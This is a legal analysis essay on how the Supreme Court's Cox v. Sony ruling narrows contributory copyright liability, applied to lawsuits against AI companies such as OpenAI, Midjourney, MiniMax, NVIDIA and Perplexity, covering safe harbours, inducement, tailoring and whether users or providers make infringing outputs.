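Companies can choose whether to meet these conditions. Section 512(l) provides that a company's failure to qualify "shall not bear adversely" on its defence that its conduct was not infringing. Cox needed that provision because the Fourth Circuit had ruled in an earlier case that Cox's policy on repeat infringers was inadequate for the period in question. The music companies still had to prove that Cox was liable, as they would if there were no safe harbour.

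Sotomayor thought Congress had offered internet providers a bargain in the safe harbour, which let them escape the risk of secondary liability if they took reasonable steps against infringement. In her view, the majority's rule removes that risk, so providers have no reason to take those steps. In her example, a provider could sell a connection without fear of liability to a customer who says a more scrupulous company cut him off after years of piracy. Cox's lawyer had conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would do nothing under the rule Cox wanted. Sotomayor added that it would not help a provider that did induce infringement either, because such a company could hardly have reasonably implemented a policy against it.

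Thomas briefly rejected a similar argument from Sony, writing that it "overreads the DMCA". The statute does not make providers liable for serving known infringers. It only creates defences, and section 512(l) confirms that a company can avoid liability without them.

His reply shows that losing the safe harbour does not make a company liable, but it does not explain what Congress thought it was protecting internet providers from. Sotomayor herself partly answered this when she observed that Congress acted without knowing how far secondary liability extended. Congress may have wanted to protect companies against a risk that nobody could measure in 1998. If so, the protection had a purpose even though a court later found the risk to be smaller.

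The safe harbour also remains more useful to some companies than to others. CircleID's *No Safe Harbor* contends that the ruling stripped it of all practical effect. This is nearly true for an internet provider that charges a flat fee, because it also faces little risk of vicarious liability. But a website that hosts users' files and sells advertising beside them can still face vicarious and direct claims, and the ruling did not change the law on those.

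### The Register and the internet providers

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, heads the US Copyright Office and advises Congress on copyright law. Nine days after the ruling, she told an audience at Stanford that the Court had thrown out many decades of law on secondary liability with very little analysis (Bloomberg Law, *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court’s ‘Shocking’ Cox Opinion*, 2026). She repeated her concerns on 12 May, telling a Senate subcommittee that the ruling had left "a bit of a hole in the law" where contributory infringement used to be (Donaldson, *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, 2026). Legis1 (2026) quotes her as saying that the ruling had "definitely altered the incentives" for online services to curb infringement.

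Perlmutter suggested that Congress might write contributory infringement into the Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service says Congress would then face choices such as how to define material contribution and how much knowledge or intent to require. Congress could also make some of the DMCA's voluntary conditions compulsory.

Perlmutter also supports a narrower measure. In her written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Shira Perlmutter* (2026), she asked Congress to let courts order internet providers to block foreign websites mainly devoted to infringement. A court could do this without ruling on the provider's fault or making it pay damages. Members of both chambers have introduced bills of this kind, according to Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy*. Blocking orders would suit a company like Cox, which can block a website without knowing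 which customers visit it. They would do little about an AI model that can draw a protected character, since it can do so without any foreign website.

Defenders of the internet providers rejected her account. IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* argues that the providers are not copyright police and still want to work with copyright owners on reasonable measures. It points out that copyright owners had been suing providers that did cooperate, and that the government's lawyers had warned the Court that lawful users could lose essential internet access because of accusations against a shared account. In Techdirt's *With Cox V. Sony The Supreme Court Provides Yet Another Internet-Protecting Decision* (2026), Cathy Gellis argues more broadly that secondary liability discourages useful services, because a company that helps the public can end up paying for what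 one member of the public does. Research libraries had also supported Cox, and the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) expects to oppose a law that reverses the decision, according to its *US Copyright Register Perlmutter Addresses Law and Policy Issues During Oversight Hearing* (2026).

If warnings and suspensions did stop 98% of the identified infringement at Cox, a provider can do a lot to stop infringement without closing accounts, and harsh liability may be unnecessary. But Cox ran that system when it could still lose a lawsuit over infringement, and it nearly had to pay $1 billion. Its record therefore cannot show how much a provider would do without that risk.

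### Ignored notices and Twitter

Within two days of the ruling, X, formerly Twitter, cited it in a lawsuit that music publishers had brought in Nashville, according to the Loyola of Los Angeles Entertainment Law Review. X argued that the publishers' remaining claims now failed as a matter of law. On 6 April the Supreme Court set aside a similar judgment against another internet provider, Grande Communications.

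X did less well in California. Michael Grecco Productions, a photographer's company, claimed it had sent Twitter takedown requests about 111 copyrighted works that users had posted, and that Twitter had done nothing. Judge Maame Ewusi-Mensah Frimpong ruled on 31 March, six days after the Supreme Court decided Cox. The case was still at the pleading stage, when a court assumes the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they state a claim. She let the claims for direct, contributory and vicarious infringement proceed, but excluded 38 of the works because the company had sued too late.

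*Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Judge Frimpong applied the older material contribution test to the contributory claim. Twitter knew about the photographs and could have taken the simple measure of removing them. She distinguished *Cox* in a footnote because Twitter had not acted on detailed notices and Grecco alleged that its infringement was wilful. Goldman suspects that she wrote most of the opinion before the Supreme Court ruled.

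Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) is more favourable to the decision. It distinguishes the cases on the ground that Cox at least tried to discourage infringement, while Twitter allegedly ignored specific complaints. On this reading, a company with an active compliance programme is safer than one that does nothing.

That distinction is sensible, but it does not fit the Supreme Court's rule. Frimpong found that Twitter's failure to remove the photographs did not show "an objective to promote" infringement, so Grecco had not shown inducement. Twitter plainly has substantial lawful uses, so it was not tailored to infringement. Thomas recognised only these two ways to prove intent. The footnote's two reasons do not help either, because Cox had also received thousands of notices and a jury had found its infringement wilful.

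A better reason to treat Twitter differently from Cox, which neither Thomas nor Frimpong gave, is that Twitter could have looked at Grecco's photographs and removed them without harming lawful uses. *Two-and-a-Half Cheers for Cotropia and Gibson on Cox v. Sony* (Sprigman 2026) describes another article, in which Cotropia and Gibson ask whether a company can stop the infringing use of its technology without also harming lawful uses. Sony could not do that with a Betamax it had already sold. Cox cannot look at a transmission that has finished, so it cannot confirm that someone infringed. YouTube can watch the video named in a notice and delete it. Sprigman admires the principle but points out that it comes from Cotropia and Gibson's reading of the opinion's subtext, since the Court explained very little. Thomas's rule refers to "the provider of a service" and makes no exception for hosts.

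Frimpong's ruling on direct infringement may matter more, because the Supreme Court's rule does not apply to it. She held that users had posted the photographs, but that keeping them online after a notice was Twitter's own act. If other courts agree, a copyright owner could turn a failed contributory claim into a direct one by sending a notice, without having to prove intent. Goldman doubts this reasoning will survive an appeal. In June another federal judge in California rejected a similar argument in *Art Records v. YouTube*, where the claimant alleged that YouTube had refused takedown requests while controlling whether the videos stayed up.

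Eminem's music publishers had a more typical result in a case against Meta. Loeb & Loeb's *Eight Mile Style, LLC v. Meta Platforms, Inc* recounts that Eight Mile Style and another company accused Meta of putting 243 songs into music libraries from which users could add them to their posts. The judge relied partly on the Supreme Court's ruling in dismissing every secondary liability claim. The publishers had not plausibly alleged that any user infringed the songs with Meta's tools, and even if they had, encouraging people to use a feature with substantial lawful uses does not amount to encouraging infringement. The vicarious claim failed because the publishers had not connected Meta's advertising income to these songs in particular.

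The direct claim survived because Meta had allegedly copied the songs into its libraries itself. An AI company that assembles its own training data can face the same kind of claim, regardless of what its users do.

### A safe harbour for model providers

A model provider facing a direct claim over an output might seek protection under section 512. The statute defines a service provider broadly enough to include a company that runs an online chatbot or image generator. But each safe harbour protects a particular activity, and generating a picture does not match any of them well.

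When a subscriber asks a hosted service for a picture of a film superhero, the company's model makes the picture from the subscriber's text. The protection for carrying data does not apply, because it covers only passing on someone else's material unchanged. Caching also concerns material that somebody else put online. The protection for hosts covers infringement "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user", but the subscriber did not give the company a picture to store. The service may later keep the picture in the subscriber's account, but the copyright owner's main complaint would be that the company created it. A company whose chatbot links to an infringing website has a better argument for protection for the link, though not for a copy of the website's text in the chatbot's answer.

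Some features of an AI service resemble ordinary hosting. When a subscriber uploads a film still and asks the model to alter it, the uploaded file is material that a user chose to store. A service may also have a public gallery where subscribers post their pictures. If a subscriber posts the superhero there, the company can argue that it stores and displays the picture at the subscriber's direction. That argument would be weaker if the company's staff chose the pictures for display. The company would still have to remove the picture after a proper notice, act on infringement it knew about, and close the accounts of repeat infringers. Even a successful argument would protect only the gallery, so the copyright owner could still sue over the making of the picture.

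The same protection could help a website where hobbyists upload models they have fine-tuned. If a copyright owner claims that a model's weights contain a copy of the superhero, the website can take that model down as it would a video. The provider that released the original weights is in a different position because it chose to publish them itself and does not store the copies other people have downloaded.

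Notice and takedown also suits stored files better than models. When YouTube removes a video, that copy is gone from the site. When an image service deletes one picture of the superhero, the model can draw another for the next subscriber who asks. To prevent that, the company would have to block requests for the character or check each new picture against it, and it might also refuse lawful requests, such as some parodies. Under Cotropia and Gibson's test, a hosted model therefore falls between the Betamax and YouTube, because its provider can see and block an output but cannot always tell whether the output infringes.

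Under section 512(l), a model provider's failure to qualify for the safe harbour does not count against its defence that it did not infringe. On a contributory claim, the copyright owner must still prove that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to it. The lack of protection matters most when a court decides that the output is the provider's own copy, because the owner then does not have to prove intent.

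## Inducement and tailoring claims against AI companies

By March 2026, many copyright owners were suing AI companies for contributory infringement, and most had based their claims on what the companies knew about their users. After *Cox*, they had to show that a company had promoted infringement or supplied something tailored to it, and several dropped their claims. The remaining claims mostly concern advertising or tools with one narrow function, not the everyday operation of a chatbot.

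### ChatGPT's users under the old test

*In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, before Judge Sidney Stein in federal court in New York, combines lawsuits by newspapers, authors and other publishers against OpenAI and its investor Microsoft. The New York Times and other news organisations accuse the companies of direct infringement for copying articles to train AI models. They also claimed that ChatGPT's users infringed by getting it to reproduce articles, and that OpenAI and Microsoft were liable for helping them.

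In April 2025 Stein let the claim over users' infringement proceed under the older material contribution test, which in New York covered even a company that only had reason to know of an infringement. According to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), the news organisations alleged that the companies had built the models from their articles and used training techniques that decided what the models would output, creating a system that could give users copies. The complaints contained more than 100 pages of sample outputs. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* quotes Stein's conclusion that these samples, together with "widely publicized" copying by users, made it plausible that users were infringing.

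Stein concluded that the defendants "at a minimum had reason to investigate and uncover end-user infringement", without requiring proof that OpenAI knew about any particular user. Before it sued, the Times had told the companies that their tools were infringing its work. According to National Law Review, Stein also relied on statements by OpenAI representatives about the company's internal disagreements over copyright.

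The companies argued that their products have substantial lawful uses. Stein thought the cases they relied on differed from this one in four ways. Courts decided those cases after seeing the evidence, not at the pleading stage, and the cases dealt with inducement, not material contribution. The companies in them had no continuing relationship with the infringers, and their products, unlike ChatGPT, did not depend on the claimants' own works.

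Stein followed the same reasoning in December 2025, when he refused to dismiss a similar claim by Ziff Davis, the publisher of Mashable and CNET, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A month earlier, another judge in New York had ruled against Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Cohere's system can look up outside sources, including news sites, and use them in its answers. News and magazine publishers alleged that 50 of 75 sample outputs copied articles word for word. Cohere replied that it did not know about any specific infringement by a user. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Advanced Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc*, the judge held that a company needs only to "know or have reason to know" of infringement, although a general awareness that it might happen is not enough.

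### Claims withdrawn after *Cox*

In June 2026 OpenAI asked Stein for judgment on the pleadings, a ruling based on the parties' written statements without hearing evidence. According to Williams in the law firm McKool Smith's *AI Litigation Tracker*, OpenAI argued that the contributory claim failed after *Cox* because the news organisations could not show that OpenAI's service was tailored to infringement. In its *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the New York Times accepted that *Cox* had "reshaped" the standard and dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI.

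Concord, a music publisher suing Anthropic over song lyrics, had already dropped its secondary liability claims. Its lawyers told Anthropic the night before a major Anthropic brief was due. Williams thinks *Cox* was the likely reason Concord dropped the claims.

On 6 August Stein dismissed with prejudice the news organisations' claims about users, so they cannot bring those claims again. He did not have to decide OpenAI's motion, because the news organisations had "agreed to exactly what OpenAI sought", as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* quotes him. He dismissed Ziff Davis's claim in the same way, except for the part about newer models, from o1 to GPT-5, which he had paused. He dismissed that part without prejudice, so Ziff Davis can bring it again.

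Stein therefore never ruled that a general chatbot passes the *Cox* test. But the Times was probably right to give up, because *Cox* removes most of his earlier reasoning. It no longer matters whether OpenAI had reason to investigate its users. A continuing relationship with users cannot make the difference either, because Cox had one with every subscriber and still won. *Cox* thus largely removes a problem that Anderson had raised in a New York University law journal. He argued that the *Sony* rule may protect AI developers only if they have no continuing relationship with users, though developers may want one to improve their products.

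*Cox* does not address Stein's remaining point, that the claimants' works went into making the product. Neither a Betamax nor an internet connection depends on anything made by the people who sued over it. This difference matters for the argument that training a model can itself be inducement.

### Tailored as a whole or in part

The Times tried to replace its lost claim with a new one against Microsoft. This time it alleged that OpenAI had directly infringed by copying the articles for training, and that Microsoft had helped. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* quotes the allegations that Microsoft had built a supercomputing platform "exclusively for OpenAI", designed it to train OpenAI's models, and "curated" it to favour the Times's work. Williams reports that Microsoft objected that the newspaper had known enough to argue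 this in 2024. Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new theories because they had not shown good cause. He did not decide whether the theory against Microsoft was sound.

One weakness of the theory was that building something for one customer is not the same as tailoring it to infringement. A computer designed for OpenAI's needs could train a model equally well on text that OpenAI had licensed. The allegation that Microsoft had selected Times articles was stronger because it concerned particular works. In September 2026 Microsoft attacked a different claim about the same computer in the book authors' lawsuits. The plaintiffs alleged that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, had built a "bespoke supercomputing system", and knew or had reason to know about the infringement. Microsoft (2026) argued that the Supreme Court had rejected exactly this combination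 of knowledge and help.

Another group of authors did better against the chip company NVIDIA because they challenged one small part of a product. They alleged that NVIDIA's NeMo Megatron Framework, a set of software tools for building language models, included scripts (short programs) for downloading a dataset called The Pile and preparing it for training. The Pile allegedly contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA compared the whole framework to Cox's internet service. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided on 5 May 2026, a federal judge in California considered the scripts separately and found that they plausibly had no lawful use, so the contributory claim survived. Frankfurt Kurnit stresses that the authors have yet to prove what the scripts were for or that their books were in the dataset.

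NVIDIA has at least two good arguments left. First, the Pile also contains material such as scientific papers and computer code, although anyone who downloads all of it gets the books too. Second, the authors must show that NVIDIA's customers infringed by downloading it. In 2025 two federal judges found that training AI models on books was fair use, but courts have not settled whether that excuses using pirated copies. Judge Vince Chhabria, who decided one of those cases, called the question difficult when he declined to send it to an appeals court early. If the customers' downloads were fair use, the scripts had a lawful use.

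*Cox* does not explain whether a court should judge a whole product or only the part that the claimant objects to. *Sony*, the Betamax case, gives little help because the studios objected to recording, which was the machine's purpose. Patent law, the origin of the *Sony* rule, gives a clearer answer. In *i4i v. Microsoft* (2010), the federal appeals court for patent cases considered an editing tool inside Microsoft Word separately from the rest of Word. If courts looked only at the whole product, a company could avoid liability for a component useful only for infringement by selling it inside something larger.

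That approach suits NVIDIA's scripts, which were written separately for one job, but it is harder to apply to a model's abilities. In example (a), the hosted service draws the film superhero with the same weights it uses for every other picture, so the company has no superhero component that it could sell separately. If a studio could define the relevant feature as "drawing this superhero", almost any general tool would fail the test. The Betamax would have failed if the Court had treated "keeping a library of Disney films" as a feature. Even drawing the superhero has some lawful uses, such as parody or work for the studio that owns the character.

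The ordinary subscription in example (a) is therefore not tailored to infringement, whichever approach a court takes. The answer could change if the company charged extra for a "superhero pack", a version of the model fine-tuned on film stills. A court that followed *Nazemian* could judge the pack separately, and the company would have to point to substantial lawful uses of the pack itself. A menu button with the hero's name on it is a closer case. The company added the button separately, but it does little more than send an ordinary request to the general model, so the studio would do better to argue that it invites infringement.

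### Advertising with the studios' characters

Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. relied on this kind of invitation when they sued the Chinese company MiniMax and an affiliate in Singapore in September 2025. MiniMax runs Hailuo AI, which makes pictures and short videos from prompts, and advertised it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". The slogan proves little, since people can use a film studio to make original films, but the studios also allege more specific promotion. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*, MiniMax advertised on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with generated images of the studios' characters and paid Instagram users to promote Hailuo with more such images. Kastner, Baxter and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Back in Court* that it sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park".

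On 22 May 2026 Judge Stanley Blumenfeld refused to dismiss the studios' claims. On contributory infringement, he found that they had alleged affirmative steps to induce it through MiniMax's targeted advertising. The ruling is a straightforward application of *Grokster*. Tutorials that teach people to generate Spider-Man encourage infringement more openly than StreamCast's most revealing advertisements, which may never have reached the public. The studios had also sent MiniMax a letter documenting infringement, and MiniMax had carried on. After *Cox* that cannot establish liability by itself, but a jury could consider it alongside the advertising as evidence of MiniMax's intent.

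The Singapore affiliate, Nanonoble, raised a more difficult objection. Contributory liability requires infringement by someone else, and Nanonoble said the studios relied mainly on 52 videos that their own lawyers had made with Hailuo. It argued that "a copyright owner cannot infringe its own copyright", as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *In MiniMax suit, Nanoble moves to dismiss Disney’s copyright claims* (2026) reports. Blumenfeld accepted the lawyers' samples as plausible evidence that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted", but they don't show what users actually made with it. The lawyer and blogger Aaron Moss has pointed out that the complaint also describes videos that subscribers posted on Instagram, showing characters such as Batman and the Simpsons. Those videos are closer to the infringement by users that the studios will have to prove.

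The Times faced a similar objection when it prompted ChatGPT with the first words or sentences of its articles to get the rest. OpenAI accused it of using deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. MiniMax has gone further and countersued the studios. It argues that Disney accepted Hailuo's terms of use by testing the service, and so breached the contract or must cover MiniMax's losses. McKool Smith calls the argument unique among these copyright cases. Disney largely denies that there was a contract.

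### Midjourney's motion

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. sued in September. The same court in Los Angeles is now hearing the cases together. The studios mainly claim that Midjourney itself infringes. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that their secondary liability claim is an alternative, in case Midjourney argues that its subscribers made the copies.

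In July 2026 Midjourney asked for judgment on the contributory claim, as OpenAI had before it. *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (MLex, 2026) reports its argument that a provider is not liable merely because some users misuse its service, and that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement to infringe. *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that Midjourney also said there was no evidence that it had displayed protected material.

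The studios responded in August with a procedural argument and a legal one. They first argued that Midjourney could not defeat their whole secondary claim with an argument about contributory infringement, because the claim also alleges vicarious liability, as Williams explains. They also argued that *Cox* still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. This second argument has some support in their allegation that Midjourney publicly uses pictures of their characters to attract new customers and persuade existing ones to upgrade, as Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review The Media Empire Strikes Back* describes.

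Williams says the studios rely on inducement rather than contributory infringement. Loeb & Loeb notes that after *Cox*, the judge in Eminem's publishers' case against Meta treated inducement as a way to prove contributory infringement, not as a separate claim. The label should matter little to the studios, because their claim satisfies *Cox* under either name if they have alleged enough about Midjourney's promotion.

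Midjourney argued in its 25 August reply that the studios had combined vague allegations with the conduct of third parties, and that this did not amount to "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). The role of third parties is probably the central issue. If Midjourney's staff chose a picture of Darth Vader for a page that sells subscriptions, the case would resemble the one against MiniMax. If subscribers posted the pictures and a gallery automatically displayed them, the display would be much weaker evidence of what Midjourney intended. Midjourney's objection that evidence is lacking is premature, because the motion tests only the pleadings.

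PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026) listed the motion as still pending before Judge John Kronstadt in mid-October 2026, and he appears not to have ruled by early December. The contributory claim should survive if the studios have tied the display of their characters to Midjourney's own decisions. But they seem to have less evidence against Midjourney than against MiniMax, which allegedly paid for tutorials.

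### Training as inducement

An image-model company could keep protected characters out of its advertising and still train its model to draw them well. Whether that training could be inducement depends on how courts read "other affirmative steps" in Justice Souter's definition in *Grokster*. Training is an act, unlike a failure to filter, which footnote 12 of the opinion says is not enough by itself for liability. The company also trains on the claimants' works, which makes it closer than Sony was to the producer of the *Ben Hur* film.

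Judges accepted versions of this argument before *Cox*. The publishers suing Cohere alleged that it had intentionally programmed its system to generate and deliver copies of their articles, and the judge counted this in favour of their inducement claim. In 2024 Judge William Orrick allowed artists to claim induced infringement against Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion, according to The Verge Today's *Stability midjourney artist lawsuit copyright trademark claims approved*. *Cox* did not overrule these decisions on inducement, because it kept that part of *Grokster*. But the Cohere decision does not establish that programming is enough without promotion, because Cohere had also marketed its product as a way to get the latest news. Fetching a particular article and returning its text is also a more deliberate use of that article than training a model on millions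 of pictures is of any one picture.

The main counterargument is that designing a general model does not prove a purpose of promoting infringement. A model trained on millions of captioned pictures learns to draw Darth Vader much as it learns to draw a bicycle. Its developers want it to follow requests and know that some people will request protected characters, but after *Cox* that knowledge is not enough. Subscribers also cannot see how a company trained its model, so the training does not encourage them the way an advertisement does. This last point is weaker, because Souter treated even unpublished plans as evidence of a company's purpose.

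Ordinary training should not count as inducement, but work aimed at protected characters might. A company might fine-tune its model on stills of one hero, tell the people who rate its pictures to reward a close likeness, or retrain a model that used to refuse requests for famous characters so that it fulfills them. Each of these decisions specifically concerns protected characters. Internal messages in which employees blamed subscriber losses on pictures that did not look enough like the films would be even stronger evidence.

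The studios suing Midjourney may soon be able to look for such evidence. On 29 September 2026 a judge approved an agreement that requires the company to hand over all the pictures and videos it used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, including their captions. Captions that name the characters would help explain how the model learned to connect "Darth Vader" with a particular costume. They would prove little about Midjourney's purpose if the company had collected them from websites along with the pictures, but more if its staff had written them.

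In example (a), the subscriber asks for the superhero by name, and the company has not used him in advertising or trained its model specifically to draw him. The company is very unlikely to be liable for contributory infringement, even if its logs show that the subscriber makes the same request every day. If the company had fine-tuned the model on the superhero's films to get a better likeness, the studio would have an arguable claim that goes beyond what the courts decided in the MiniMax and Cohere cases.

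An inducement claim is weaker if the subscriber asks only for "a hero in a cape above a city at night" and gets a famous character, because the subscriber did not choose that character. The studios similarly allege in their own lawsuits that Hailuo's outputs often contain costumes and backgrounds that the prompt did not mention, and that Midjourney's model can produce a protected character when the prompt does not identify one. Those facts support a claim that the company made the copy itself more than they support an inducement claim.

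## Who makes the copy when a model answers a prompt

A copyright owner who cannot prove inducement or tailoring can still win by showing that the company itself made the infringing copy, since direct infringement requires no fault. If the user made the copy, the owner has only the secondary claims that *Cox* narrowed, and the company is probably not liable.

A company therefore gains much more from arguing that its users make the copies than it did before *Cox*. Six days before that ruling, the lawyer Garhart (2026) wrote in *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* that winning this argument would narrow a lawsuit without ending it, because the copyright owner could still rely on the material contribution test. After *Cox*, the owner can no longer rely on that test.

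Garhart was writing about Perplexity, a San Francisco company whose "answer engine" searches the web and has a language model write an answer from what it finds. Several publishers are suing Perplexity, which has argued since November 2025 that its users make any infringing copies in the answers. Perplexity's *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026), filed in February against the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune, conceded that the newspapers' secondary liability claim "at least invokes the correct legal frameworks". After the newspapers amended their complaints, Perplexity filed a new version of the memorandum in April, three weeks after *Cox*. It dropped the concession and argued that *Cox* defeated the contributory claim too.

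### The person who presses the button

Perplexity relies on a rule from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995) that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation" (quoted in National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability*, 2026). Dennis Erlich, a former Scientology minister, had posted writings by the church's founder, L. Ron Hubbard, to an internet discussion group. The messages passed through Netcom, an internet service provider whose computers automatically stored them for eleven days and sent them on. A federal judge in California held that Netcom had not directly infringed, comparing it to the owner of a photocopier that the public uses. The judge reasoned that otherwise every computer that relayed Erlich's messages would have infringed.

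The volition requirement concerns whether the defendant's own conduct caused the copying. The name is misleading because, as Garhart points out, the rule has never required an intention to infringe.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, applied the rule to a remote television recorder in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). Customers of the cable company Cablevision chose programmes from home, and the company's computers recorded and stored them for each customer. The programmes' owners sued Cablevision for direct infringement only. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because volition comes from "the person who actually presses the button", not from the machine's owner. Cablevision had chosen which channels to carry, but the court thought that choice too remote from any particular recording.

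Three passages in the Cablevision opinion matter for AI models. The court distinguished a customer who commands a machine, which simply obeys, from one who asks a human employee to make the copy. It observed that Cablevision chose channels, not individual programmes, and so had less control over the content than in its video-on-demand service, where it picked each title. It did not decide whether someone could contribute so much to a copy that they would be directly liable even though another person made it.

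The Supreme Court considered a related question in *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014). Aereo kept thousands of tiny antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a broadcast programme, Aereo's system tuned an antenna to it, made a copy for that subscriber and streamed it a few seconds later. Six justices held that Aereo itself publicly performed the programmes, because its service so closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought within the Copyright Act in 1976. Justice Breyer's majority opinion concerned performance rather than copying. He wrote that a user's choice of content might well matter for other kinds of service, and the majority neither adopted nor rejected the volition rule.

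Justice Scalia's dissent in *Aereo*, which Justices Thomas and Alito joined, adopted the volitional conduct requirement for direct infringement. Scalia noted that a copy shop and Netflix both respond automatically to customers, but the copy shop's customers bring the material, whereas Netflix selects the films it offers. He therefore thought that Netflix could directly infringe and the copy shop could not, and that Aereo was more like the copy shop. The dissent is not law, but lower courts have continued to require volitional conduct since *Aereo* was decided in 2014, and Thomas later wrote the opinion in *Cox*.

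### Perplexity's argument

Encyclopaedia Britannica and its dictionary subsidiary Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity in September 2025. Their *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (2025) alleges that Perplexity copies their articles, feeds them to its retrieval system and repackages them in its answers. The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued in December, and CNN followed. Perplexity has filed the same kind of motion in each case. It called Britannica's examples "atypical usage", according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025), and denied liability to CNN for automated responses to prompts, according to Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit*.

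The April memorandum sets out the argument most fully. It has five steps:

1. A company infringes directly only if its own volitional conduct causes the copy.
2. When a system copies something automatically at a user's request, the user causes the copy, as Cablevision's customers did.
3. This remains true if the company decides what material is available, and even if it designed the system to make copies.
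4. Perplexity's engine is fully automatic. It receives the prompt, retrieves related material, combines the two and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. Nobody at Perplexity does anything in between.
5. The copied answers in the newspapers' complaints came from prompts that asked for particular articles.

Perplexity concludes that whoever typed the prompts made the copies, and suspects that the newspapers or their lawyers typed them. The motions do not challenge the newspapers' separate claim that Perplexity infringed earlier by copying articles from their websites to build its search index.

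No judge in these cases appears to have ruled on the argument by early December 2026. Perplexity pointed out that the argument was also not before Judge Stein when the claims against OpenAI came up in 2025.

### What automation proves

Few copyright lawyers would dispute the first step. The fourth is probably true but proves little, because no employee acts between a customer's click and the start of a film on Netflix either. The authorities Perplexity cites show that a company can directly infringe through an automatic system. One is a 2016 Second Circuit decision about MP3tunes, which stored people's music online. The company's system fetched album covers that no user had specifically requested, and the court found that this was volitional conduct by the company.

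The difference between MP3tunes and Cablevision is whether the user asked for the particular work. Perplexity accepts this distinction, which makes the fifth step the most important part of the argument. That step fits a prompt that asks the engine to "provide the contents of" a named Tribune article, but not the newspapers' broader allegation that the engine often reproduces passages word for word when someone merely asks about events they have reported. A person who asks what happened at a city council meeting wants the facts, which nobody owns, and did not choose any Tribune paragraphs that appear in the answer.

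### Where the expression comes from

The most obvious objection to treating a model as a copying machine is that the model adds content the customer did not provide. A photocopier reproduces what the customer puts on the glass, but a person who asks an image service for a film superhero supplies just a name. The model supplies the face, costume and pose, which it can draw only because of its training. *Cartoon Network* gives this objection some support by distinguishing between commanding a machine and asking an employee. A painter who copies a film character at a customer's request infringes. A model is much closer to the painter than to a photocopier, because it interprets the request and fills in what the customer left out.

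Perplexity has a good argument that a user can make a copy without supplying the original. Cablevision's customers chose programmes that arrived through Cablevision's cables, and the Second Circuit still held that the customers made the recordings. But each customer received exactly the finished programme they had picked, whereas an image model determines almost everything about the picture, even when the prompt names the character.

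This objection is weaker for Perplexity than for an image service. If a user asks for an article by its title and receives its text, the engine has not determined any of the wording. The more exactly an output reproduces a work the user identified, the more the service resembles Cablevision's recorder.

A court has already treated users as the makers of AI outputs when the users supplied the original work. *Barkley v. Quizlet*, decided by a federal court in California on 14 July 2026, concerned a study website whose tools summarise material and write practice tests. Some students had uploaded nursing test-preparation materials published by Barkley & Associates. Quizlet runs its tools on models from OpenAI and Google and trains none of its own. According to Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026), the judge ruled for Quizlet without a trial because its tools worked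 only after users had selected or supplied the material. Barkley's screenshots of copied text did not help its case because they came from prompts about user-made flashcards.

The Quizlet decision is the closest American support for Perplexity's position, and it applies well to summarising uploaded documents. If a student pastes in a chapter and asks a chatbot to repeat it, the student makes the copy. But students gave the model Barkley's text, whereas Perplexity itself retrieved the text in the Perplexity cases.

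### Who chose the material

Perplexity argues that a company can select the available material without making the copies, because Cablevision was free to choose its channels. A company that trains a model can make the same argument, and the comparison is fair if the company gathered its training data in bulk. A developer that copies billions of web pages has not chosen a particular Tribune article, just as Cablevision did not choose a particular episode. Perplexity stresses that the newspapers' work is a minuscule part of what its engine can reach.

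The argument becomes weaker as the company's selection of training data becomes more specific. A company that buys a collection of film stills, or puts extra weight on one newspaper's archive, starts to look like Cablevision's video-on-demand service, or like Netflix in Scalia's dissent. But the company may finish training months before anyone types the prompt, and an answer that copies one article may depend on choices about millions of others. Both facts help the company under *Cartoon Network*, where the test was whether the defendant's conduct was close enough to the copying.

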